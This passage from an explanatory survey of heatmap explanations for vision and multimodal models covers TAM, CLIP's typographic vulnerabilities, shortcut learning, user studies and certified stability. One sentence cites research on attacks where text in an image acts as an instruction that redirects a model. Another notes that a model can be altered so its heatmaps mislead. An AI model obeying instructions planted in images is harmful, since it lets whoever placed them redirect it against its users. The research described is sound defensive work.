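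Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, noticed that such maps carry over heat from earlier words. In a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate. Their Token Activation Map (TAM) subtracts this interference:

1. Make a map $A_k$ for every token in the question and in the answer so far, and a map $A$ for the token to explain.
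2. Average the earlier maps, weighting each by how strongly its token is related to the current one. Leave out earlier copies of the same token. Call the result $E$.
3. Find the number $s$ that makes $sE$ as close as possible to $A$ in the least-squares sense.
4. Subtract $sE$ from $A$, smooth the result with a filter that suppresses isolated hot cells, and remove negative values.

Suppose a grid has three cells, covering the plate, the fork and the table. The map for "fork" is [4, 3, 0] and the average of the earlier maps is [4, 0, 0]. The best $s$ is 1, so the difference is [0, 3, 0], where only the fork's cell is nonzero.

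But two words can correctly depend on the same place. If the answer is "a red bus" and the maps for "red" and "bus" are both [4, 4, 0], the subtraction leaves nothing for "bus" when "red" dominates the average. Li and colleagues call this step "estimated causal inference", but it changes neither the image nor the text. It only removes what two maps have in common, so a TAM map is better described as showing what is new at a word compared with earlier words.

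They tested it on COCO captions with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that accepts images and text. "Object words" measures how much the map overlaps the object, for words that name an object. "Function words" measures how much of the image the map leaves unhighlighted for words such as "is" and "the". The last column is the harmonic mean of the two, and all values are percentages.

| Method | Object words | Function words | Combined |
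|---|---|---|---|
| CAM or Grad-CAM | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 19.52 | 62.83 | 29.78 |
| LayerCAM | 11.43 | 84.88 | 20.15 |
| Attention weights | 8.20 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
| CLIP Surgery's changed architecture | 15.69 | 63.82 | 25.19 |
| TAM | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |

On this dataset, TAM improved on plain CAM's combined score by 5.45 to 11.01 points across all seven models tested. The subtraction accounts for most of the gain on function words. The special filter matters less, since replacing it with an ordinary Gaussian filter gave 38.16.

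Li and colleagues acknowledge that these measures don't test faithfulness. The function-word score also relies on the assumption that a word like "is" needs no visual evidence, and a blank map would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues reject removal tests because changing the image changes the text that follows. A removal test can avoid this problem by keeping the earlier text fixed and measuring only the probability of the chosen token as parts of the image are removed.

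*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) also works with the probability of one token after fixed text. It divides the image into regions and looks for a short ordered list $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{r} F(\pi_{:r})$$

where $F(\pi_{:r})$ scores how well the first $r$ regions explain the token. A list does well if its first few regions already explain a lot, much as in the insertion test.

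Earlier words can also carry evidence from the image to the answer. Suppose a model first writes that a road sign is octagonal and then answers "stop". It may have read the shape from the image when it wrote "octagonal" and relied on that word for the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tries to follow such indirect routes from image tokens through the model's written reasoning to the answer, by scoring how much each earlier token contributes directly to each later one. If the sign contributes 0.8 to "octagonal" and "octagonal" contributes 0.5 to "stop", multiplying the two scores, as relevance propagation does, gives the sign an indirect contribution of 0.4. TAM might remove the sign's highlighting from the map for "stop" because the map for "octagonal" had already highlighted it.

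Covering the sign can test either kind of claim. If the word "octagonal" stays in the text, a fall in the probability of "stop" shows how much the model still relies on the image at that point. If the model generates its reasoning again with the sign covered, the change in its answer also includes the effect of visual evidence that would have reached the answer through the written reasoning.

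## When words in the image attract the heatmap

A heatmap for an object can also highlight the object's name if the name appears in the picture. *gScoreCAM* shows a CLIP heatmap, made with RISE, that covers both the suitcases and the printed word "baggage" in a crowded COCO photograph. The paper presents this map as noisy, and the heat on the word would spoil a box drawn around the luggage. But RISE highlights pixels whose presence tends to raise the score, so the map may be correctly showing that the word made the photograph a better match for the prompt.

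Heat on a word therefore means either that the score depended on the word or that the map is wrong. The map looks the same in both cases, so it takes a further test to tell which is true.

### Channels that respond to a thing and its name

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNets, the layer CAM methods usually target. One channel responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a person detector in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responded to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

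These channels can produce either kind of map. Suppose a channel has an activation of 5 on a suitcase and 4 on the word "baggage". In any method with one weight per channel, that channel adds 80% as much heat to the word as to the suitcase, even if its activation at the word's position has no effect on the head's output.

CLIP often uses the words in an image to classify it. Goh and colleagues pasted text onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified them with a linear layer on top of CLIP's features. Adding "trash" changed the top class to "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, although the letters altered only about 7.6% of the pixels. Adding "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" in 46.5%. The text doesn't have to be the class name, so someone checking a heatmap should also look for related words. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, describes a channel for finance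 that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". That string can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

Dani and colleagues found a similar contrast between networks. Their maps for "pizza" picked out the written word in CLIP's features, but not in those of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. These maps show what a language model can decode from the features at each position, so they are evidence that CLIP's features represent the word, but not that the word raised a particular score.

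### Separating the word from the object

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that CLIP confuses written words with the things they name because text on products and signs often appears next to those things. To test how similar the two are to CLIP, they used only its image encoder to compare photographs with pictures of class names printed on a white background. The closest name was correct for 10.58% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.1% expected by chance.

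CLIP's ability to recognise letters doesn't depend entirely on their meaning, though. Given a picture of a nonsense string, CLIP found the same string among 20,000 typed ones 61.77% of the time, compared with 76.38% for real words. Materzyńska and colleagues therefore tried to remove the spelling information while keeping the rest. They trained a matrix $W$ that reduces CLIP's image and text vectors from 512 to 256 numbers, and replaced the usual similarity with

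$$S_W = \cos(W F_I, W F_T)$$

Training brought each photograph closer to a copy with a random word added, and moved that copy away from the word. A penalty on $\|I - WW^T\|$ kept the matrix $W$ close to orthogonal, which preserved more of the original information.

Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading written labels. It fell from 56.72% to 50.37% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the removed dimensions evidently also held some information about objects. A heatmap could use $S_W$ as its target score, but it would explain the projected similarity, not CLIP's own.

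In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues looked for the parts of CLIP's vision transformers that pass written words on to the class token. They ranked the attention heads by how much of their attention falls on patches containing text. They then switched off the highest-ranked heads one at a time, skipping any that didn't help and stopping before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point. In ViT-B, this removed 8 of 144 heads and raised accuracy on photographs with misleading words from 46.94% to 66.84%. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) finds such heads without labelled data and reports improvements of up to 46.9% across five CLIP models, with at most 1% lost on general image recognition.

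Switching off these heads could also produce a heatmap that is clearly wrong. Hufe and colleagues change only what the heads add to the class token, so the patch tokens still contain information about the text. A method that compares the prompt with the patch tokens, like TCLIP, would probably still highlight the word even though CLIP's score now depends on it much less.

### Newer vision-language models

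Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed everyday objects next to unrelated words handwritten on sticky notes, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". They made a second version of each of the 1,162 photographs by painting over the word in the colour of the note. The models had to choose between the object and the word. The table shows how often they chose the object.

| Model | Word painted over | Word visible |
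|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 99.22% | 33.85% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.22% | 81.40% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.42% | 81.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. One architecture, ViT-B/16, scored from 68.39% to 91.82% depending on its training data. Both LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder from the first row, so a larger language model seems able to correct for much of the encoder's weakness.

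The newest commercial models may do better than those in the table, which all date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem persists in models built on CLIP. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that adjusting the text-sensitive parts of the image encoder substantially improves how well several recent models answer questions about images with distracting text. *QuISE* (2026) describes attacks in which the text in an image acts as an instruction. In that case, a highlight on the text may show what redirected the model rather than what it recognised.

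### The cover-the-word test

Covering the word, and then other areas of the same size, shows whether the score depended on the word.

1. Record the raw score for the prompt, not only its probability.
2. Cover the letters with the colour of the surface behind them, as Westerhoff and colleagues did. This leaves the sign or sticky note in place, so only the writing changes.
3. Cover patches of the same size and shape in several other places, avoiding the object, and average the changes in score.
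4. Replace the word with an unrelated one of the same length. This separates the word's meaning from the mere presence of letters.
5. Cover the object and leave the word, then cover both.
6. Make a new heatmap for each version, and compare the maps before normalisation.

The word's effect is the drop in cosine similarity from covering it minus the average drop from covering an equal area elsewhere. The table applies the test to a photograph of suitcases and the word "baggage", with "luggage" as the prompt. The numbers are invented similarities, multiplied by 100, for three imaginary models whose original heatmaps all highlight the word.

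| Version of the photograph | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Word covered | 24.0 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Equal area covered elsewhere, average | 26.8 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| Word replaced by "bandage" | 24.1 | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| Suitcases covered | 23.0 | 19.2 | 26.2 |
| Word and suitcases covered | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

In model A, covering the word lowers the score by 3.0 and covering other areas lowers it by 0.2. The word's effect is therefore 2.8, so the heatmap correctly highlighted the word. Replacing it with "bandage" lowers the score about as much as covering it does, which suggests that the word's meaning matters.

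In model B, covering the word has no more effect than covering anything else. The word doesn't help when the suitcases are missing either, since 19.2 is almost the same as 19.0. The highlight on the word was therefore wrong.

Model C behaves like model B while the suitcases are visible. With the suitcases removed, the word alone keeps the score at 26.2, so either one is enough. Score-CAM and RISE, which test regions by showing them, can highlight such a word. The highlight correctly shows that the word can support the score, but the score in the original photograph did not depend on it.

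The new heatmaps can't replace the scores in this test. In all three models, the heat on the word may vanish along with the letters, because the channel that responded to them is no longer active there. In model B this happens with little change in the score. If the heat stays, something other than the letters caused it, such as the edge of the sign.

Hufe and colleagues used text-detection software to blur the writing across a whole dataset. ViT-B's accuracy on photographs with misleading words rose from 46.94% to 68.52%, close to its 74.36% on the original photographs, so the words caused most of the drop in accuracy. The rest of the gap may remain because the text or the blur hid parts of the objects.

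A misleading word can also determine the model's answer without appearing on the heatmap someone checks. In the clock photograph, the map for "clock" may cover only the clock, while the note raises the score for "taxi" above the score for "clock". A Finer-CAM map that compares "taxi" with "clock" could reveal the note, and covering the note would measure how much it changes the difference between the two scores.

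### The apple labelled "iPod"

The best-known example is an apple with a paper label that says "iPod". *gScoreCAM* reports that without the label, CLIP assigns a probability of 85.6% to "Granny Smith" and 0.4% to "iPod". With the label, the probabilities are 0.1% and 99.7%. The paper then compares heatmaps for separate prompts and reports that CLIP distinguishes the apple, the "iPod" and even the background. It concludes that CLIP gets the answer wrong only because the task requires one label for a scene with several objects.

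The heatmaps support part of this conclusion. If the heat for "Granny Smith" falls on the apple even with the label in the image, the features still contain information about the apple that matches the right prompt. The results of Materzyńska and colleagues also support this, because their projection could not have recovered so many objects if the written labels had erased them from the image vector.

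But the picture doesn't contain an iPod. A map for "iPod" that highlights the label shows that the word matches the prompt for the device, and that confusion is what needs explaining. The scene contains several objects only if a written word counts as an object. The task also has a clear answer for a person, and GPT-4o chose the object in 96.82% of similar photographs.

Normalised heatmaps also can't show whether the label weakened the match with "Granny Smith". The probabilities show only how the difference between the two logits changed. Before the label, the difference was $\ln(85.6/0.4) \approx 5.4$ in favour of "Granny Smith". Afterwards it was $\ln(99.7/0.1) \approx 6.9$ in favour of "iPod". These invented logits show two ways in which that could happen:

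| | Granny Smith | iPod |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 28.0 | 22.6 |
| With label, if it only supports "iPod" | 28.0 | 34.9 |
| With label, if it also weakens the apple's match | 20.0 | 26.9 |

If the second row is right, the apple matches its prompt as well as before, and a system that accepts several labels could still find it. If the third row is right, accepting several labels might not help, because a system that accepts every label scoring above 25 would miss the apple.

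The raw scores would settle this, preferably with scores for a blank label of the same size, since the paper label also hides part of the apple. It would also help to add the prompt "an apple with a label that says iPod". If this prompt scored higher than "iPod", the list of possible answers would partly explain the result. If "iPod" still scored higher, the single-label explanation would look much weaker.

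### Watermarks and hospital markers

An ordinary classifier can rely on text without recognising words. A watermark or a letter on an X-ray is a visual pattern, and the classifier can learn to use it if it often appears with one class in the training data. If a heatmap highlights the watermark on a photograph of a horse, the classifier may have learned such a shortcut.

Suppose half of a set of X-rays come from hospital A, which puts a distinctive marker in the corner, and half from hospital B, which doesn't. Suppose also that 80% of the patients at A and 10% of those at B have pneumonia. A classifier that predicted pneumonia only when it detected the marker would be right 85% of the time without using the lungs. Testing the classifier on new X-rays from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the marker would work equally well on them.

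If the heatmap highlights the marker, one can cover it on X-rays from A and paste it onto X-rays from B. If covering it lowered the pneumonia score and pasting it raised the score, that would be strong evidence that the classifier uses the marker. Pasting helps because the patch that covers the marker might itself lower the score.

A model may be using a shortcut even if the heatmap shows no heat on the marker. If hospital B had its own marker, that marker would count against pneumonia, so ReLU would remove it from the map. On a 7 × 7 grid, you also can't tell whether heat in a corner comes from a small marker, the edge of the scan or the patient's shoulder.

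Medical versions of CLIP can have both problems, because they may respond to a word's meaning as well as its appearance. Hufe and colleagues added misleading diagnoses to photographs of skin lesions, and accuracy on one melanoma dataset fell from 84.10% to 62.10%. Switching off the text-sensitive heads brought it back to 81.40%. They also found that an X-ray version of CLIP represents added words more clearly than the skin version does, and suggest that the "R" markers common in X-ray training data may be the reason. Showing that the markers affect its diagnoses would require covering them and measuring the change.

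## What people can infer from a heatmap

If a faithful heatmap highlights a person's face, something about the face raised the score. The map doesn't show whether this was the hair, the skin colour or the expression, and people easily assume an answer without noticing.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results of an image search for each. The network did well on other images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the team inferred that the network had learned a gender stereotype.

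They were probably right. The maps helped by suggesting what to check, but most of the evidence came from elsewhere. The network had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team then added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, keeping the classes the same size, and the retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

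### What each inference needs

| Inference | Evidence it needs besides the map |
|---|---|
| "The model looked here" | A proof that the map is exact for this network, or a removal test with controls |
| "It used this object" | A larger fall in the score from covering the object than from covering the same area elsewhere |
| "It used it for the right reason" | Tests that change one property at a time, such as the object's colour but not its shape |
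| "It will do so again" | The same tests on many images, including images from other sources |
| "Its answer is right" | The model's accuracy on similar images with known answers |

Saying that a network "looked" at a region is misleading, because a convolutional network applies its filters to the whole image. A cold region either added little to the class score or counted against it. The maps also don't closely resemble human gaze. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from a model that answers questions about images with records of where people had looked to find the answers. Over 1,374 pairs of questions and images, the rank correlation was 0.136, where random maps would give zero.

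Each map also covers only one image. A classifier may recognise a cow by its horns in one photograph and by the grass in the next, and someone who sees only the first map can't tell. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) notes that a convincing map may not show why a classifier generalises poorly, and that many wrong outputs look as confident as correct ones.

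### Telling classes and models apart

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with crowd workers. In the first, 43 workers saw explanation pictures for photographs that contained two kinds of object, and said which of the two each picture depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. The test used 90 combinations of photograph and object, with nine answers for each picture. If workers had to choose one of two answers, guessing would give about 50%, so the Guided Grad-CAM result would be about 11 points above chance.

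In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and AlexNet for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20. Workers rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

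The workers favoured the better network without seeing either one make a mistake. But most of that preference also appeared with Guided Backpropagation, whose pictures hardly change when a network's weights are replaced with random ones. The workers may have preferred the cleaner pictures, and a study of one pair of networks can't rule this out.

Both studies also used Guided Grad-CAM, in which a worker can recognise a cat from its outlined ears and whiskers. The results are therefore weak evidence about the plain, coarse heatmaps that most people publish.

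### Judging whether the model is right

People often use a heatmap to decide whether to accept a prediction. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay users. Each user saw photographs with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and said whether the label was correct. Some groups also saw an explanation. One control was a salient-object map, which highlights whatever stands out in the photograph, regardless of the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training images of the predicted class.

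The table shows how often users judged correctly on unaltered photographs, in per cent. The classifier was right on half of them.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dog breeds, label right | Dog breeds, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85.62 | 60.80 | 75.14 | 41.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.14 | 59.38 | 77.85 | 39.47 |
| Salient-object map | 83.77 | 60.42 | 71.17 | 46.18 |
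| Three training images | 89.28 | 63.33 | 79.56 | 33.01 |

Grad-CAM made users slightly better at accepting correct labels and slightly worse at rejecting wrong ones. This is what would happen if the heatmap made them accept labels more often, regardless of whether the labels were correct. Whether the heatmap helps then depends on how often the model is right. At the rates for dog breeds, Grad-CAM would raise users' accuracy by about 1.7 points if the model were right 80% of the time, and lower it by about 0.8 points if the model were right 30% of the time.

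The study by Nguyen and colleagues can support different conclusions about whether heatmaps help people judge a classifier's labels, depending on which photographs are counted. The full ImageNet test included photographs that the team had altered to fool the classifier, so two thirds of the labels were wrong. Users scored 72.58% with Grad-CAM and 72.44% without it. When the team left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match how often easy and hard cases occur in ImageNet, users scored 88.77% with the best heatmap method and 84.79% without a heatmap. The classifier alone, accepting every label above a fixed confidence, scored 80.79%.

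For dog breeds, the classifier alone scored 81.14% after the same weighting, and users did worse with or without heatmaps. Most people can recognise a kettle and overrule a wrong label, but few can tell one breed of mountain dog from another, and a heatmap that highlights the dog's body doesn't teach them how. Users found confident mistakes especially hard to catch. When the classifier named the wrong breed with at least 80% confidence, users rejected the label 25.86% of the time without a heatmap and 19.59% with Grad-CAM.

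*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) also found that people tend to believe the model. Its 19 studies, each with 50 crowd workers, covered four explanation methods. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, workers found 72.4% of the correct predictions convincing, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

Their main test showed workers four heatmaps of one photograph, each for a different class, with the class names removed. Workers had to pick the map for the true class, and guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. When asked instead to pick the map for the class the model had chosen, they were right 53.6% of the time on the photographs it had misclassified. On those photographs, the maps therefore gave workers some information about the model's choice but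 almost none about the true class. This is expected, because a Grad-CAM map is computed from the model's own scores.

People liked having explanations anyway. On average across the studies, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

Heatmaps with better localisation scores don't necessarily help people judge a model's predictions. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a map located the object and how confident people were in the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 between localisation scores and users' accuracy.

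### Learning to predict the model

A heatmap could still help people understand how a model tends to behave. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured this by having 1,150 crowd workers learn to predict a classifier's output. Workers first saw images with the classifier's answers and, in some groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for new images without heatmaps, so they had to remember a general rule.

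The table shows percentage accuracy in the last of three sessions. The control map highlighted eye-catching regions without using the classifier. "Utility" is accuracy with Grad-CAM divided by accuracy with no map, over all three sessions.

| Task | No map | Control map | Grad-CAM | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9 | 61.4 | 84.1 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 78.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 1.10 |
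| ImageNet, half of the images misclassified | 58.8 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped most with huskies and wolves because the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Once people see that the heat falls beside the animal, they can work out the classifier's rule. With leaves, people need to know what the classifier detects as well as where it detects it. On the ImageNet images, none of the six heatmap methods improved on having no map. If the heat covers the main object whether the classifier is right or wrong, the heat's location can't explain a mistake.

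Colin and colleagues report that faithfulness scores didn't predict which heatmaps would help people. A better predictor was how hard people found it to identify the highlighted feature. A heatmap therefore seems most useful when people can tell what the feature is from its location, as they can with a snowy background or a watermark.

### Studies with doctors

Medical images are more like the dog breed example than the husky example, because the important difference is often a subtle feature of the highlighted tissue. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed five heatmaps for a muscle disease. Most thought the maps had little diagnostic value and complained that the highlighted areas were too broad or in the wrong place. These opinions don't show whether the maps changed any diagnoses.

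*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) examined physicians' decisions. For each type of explanation, physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Across all types, half trusted the false diagnoses, and physicians made the most false diagnoses when shown heatmaps. Even with the best type, a bounding box with a written report, 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. With only two cases per type, the ranking may depend heavily on the cases chosen, but the high trust in false diagnoses fits the results for lay users.

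Doctors can also reject a correct answer because of its heatmap. In one case from *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), the model correctly classified a lesion as malignant, but seven of eight readers thought its heatmap focused on the wrong region. Seven kept their original diagnosis of benign, and one senior reader changed to malignant. This single case was chosen because it was controversial, and the readers might have kept their diagnoses even without a heatmap. A highlight that seems misplaced doesn't show that the diagnosis is wrong, because the map may be unfaithful or the model may have used a real sign that the readers overlooked.

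### Adding words to the map

Since a heatmap doesn't show which property mattered, some researchers add a description. In *TextCAM*, Zhao and colleagues use CLIP to name the features behind a map from an ordinary image classifier:

1. For each channel $k$, they find the training images with the highest and lowest average activation.
2. They encode these images with CLIP and find the direction $p_k$ in CLIP's vector space that best separates the two groups.
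3. They add up these directions, multiplying each by the channel's weight $\alpha_k$ and its average activation $F_k$ in the image being explained:

$$T_c = \sum_k \alpha_k F_k \, p_k$$

4. They look for a short list of words whose CLIP vectors add up to nearly the same vector:

$$\min_{\omega \geq 0} \; \frac{1}{2} \|T_c - E\omega\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|\omega\|_1 + \lambda_2 \, \omega^\top G \, \omega$$

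The columns of $E$ are the word vectors, and $\omega$ contains the weight of each word. The second term keeps the list of words short. The third penalizes choosing near-synonyms together, because $G$ contains the similarities between different words.

An extension divides the channels among the chosen words and draws a separate map for each word. For example, "feathered" and "long-necked" get different maps for a photograph of an egret.

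The weighting in step 3 is sound for a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, because $\alpha_k F_k$ is then proportional to the channel's share of the logit. The channel names are less reliable. If a channel detects ripples but the images that activate it most are all of ducks, CLIP may label it "duck". The names also come from a fixed vocabulary, so the method can't name a property outside it.

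The heatmaps of the shape and colour classifiers covered the same object, but TextCAM chose the right word from a list of six for all 100 test images of each classifier. For example, it chose "ball" for the shape classifier and "red" for the colour classifier. These words were also the classifiers' class names, so a program that printed the predicted class would do just as well whenever the prediction was correct. The test shows that TextCAM can tell the two classifiers apart, but not that it can discover a property nobody had thought of.

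A second experiment used a shape classifier trained on images in which 90% of cubes were blue, 90% of balls red and 90% of cylinders yellow. Switching off the 175 of its 2,048 channels most closely tied to colour raised its accuracy on colour-balanced images from 75.67% to 84.33%. TextCAM's words shifted from colour to shape, while the Grad-CAM maps stayed in about the same place, which shows that a heatmap can miss a change in the features a classifier uses. However, the team chose the channels with a separate colour classifier, not with TextCAM.

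The change also probably did not remove much of the classifier's reliance on colour. Accuracy on images with the usual colours rose too, from 87.67% to 95.33%, so the classifier was still 11 points more accurate on those images than on the others, down from 12.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks on different kinds of pictures. As one would expect, TextCAM mostly gave shape words for sketches and more colour words for clip art. But the words depend on how CLIP encodes the pictures, and colourless sketches might produce shape words regardless of what the network had learned. Running TextCAM on an untrained network would help check this.

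A more direct test is to change the property and nothing else. If recolouring a red ball blue lowers its "ball" score, the model was using colour. TextCAM's words can suggest which properties to try.

### Small changes to the image

Heatmaps can also change when the prediction doesn't. On a network with global average pooling, the maps [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 4]] give the same logit because they have the same average. If a slight change to the image moved the heat from one corner to the other, the logit would stay the same. Such a shift may reflect a real switch to different evidence, but it still makes a general claim about what the network relies on much less safe.

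*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2020) notes that earlier researchers made invisible changes to images that left the classification correct but produced nonsensical maps. The paper's method, CORGI, computes how much an image can change before the set of the map's $k$ hottest cells might change.

CORGI considers every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most $\delta$. An existing method supplies a lower limit $l^k_{ij}$ and an upper limit $u^k_{ij}$ for each cell of each channel. With classifier weights $w_k$, the lowest possible value of a cell in the CAM is at least

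$$L_{ij} = \sum_{w_k > 0} w_k \, l^k_{ij} + \sum_{w_k < 0} w_k \, u^k_{ij}$$

Swapping $l$ and $u$ gives the upper limit. Suppose one channel has weight 1 and can range from 3 to 5 at some cell, while another has weight −1 and can range from 0 to 1. The map's value there must lie between 3 − 1 = 2 and 5 − 0 = 5. If no other cell can exceed 2, this cell is sure to remain the hottest. For a set of $k$ cells to be sure to remain the hottest $k$, each one's lower limit must be at least as high as the upper limit of every cell outside the set.

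CORGI then searches for the largest $\delta$ that passes. The printed algorithm appears to swap the two updates in this search, so an implementation should try a larger $\delta$ after one passes.

The guarantee is strict but covers only very small changes. For one "no entry" sign and the 15 hottest cells, the certified $\delta$ was 0.0009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the search range suggests, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store is about 0.0039, which would be larger than any change the certificate covers. In an attack with a limit of 0.002, 14 of the 15 cells stayed among the hottest, and with a limit of 0.07 only 3 did.

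Gu and colleagues tested the method on 200 traffic signs from two classes. After they left out nine outliers, the smallest successful attack was typically about five times the certified limit. The true limit lies between the two. Each certificate took about a minute to compute, even though the network had only four convolutional layers and its input images were only 48 × 48 pixels. Gu and colleagues say the method doesn't yet scale to the networks used in self-driving cars.

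The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the predicted class stays the same, which needs a separate calculation. It applies to CAM, and Gu and colleagues leave Grad-CAM to future work. But on the networks that CAM requires, both methods rank the cells identically before ReLU, so the result should also hold for Grad-CAM when the target is the same logit.

Stability isn't evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always drew the same centred blob would be stable too. The stability certificate also assumes that the model is unchanged, but someone can alter a model so that its heatmaps mislead while its predictions stay the same.

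For larger networks, a rough check is to make new maps from slightly brightened, shifted or recompressed copies of the image, and record how often the hottest region moves. It also helps to rank the cells by value and draw any outline at a large gap between neighbouring values. Gu and colleagues found that the larger this gap was, the more the image had to change before the set of highlighted cells changed.
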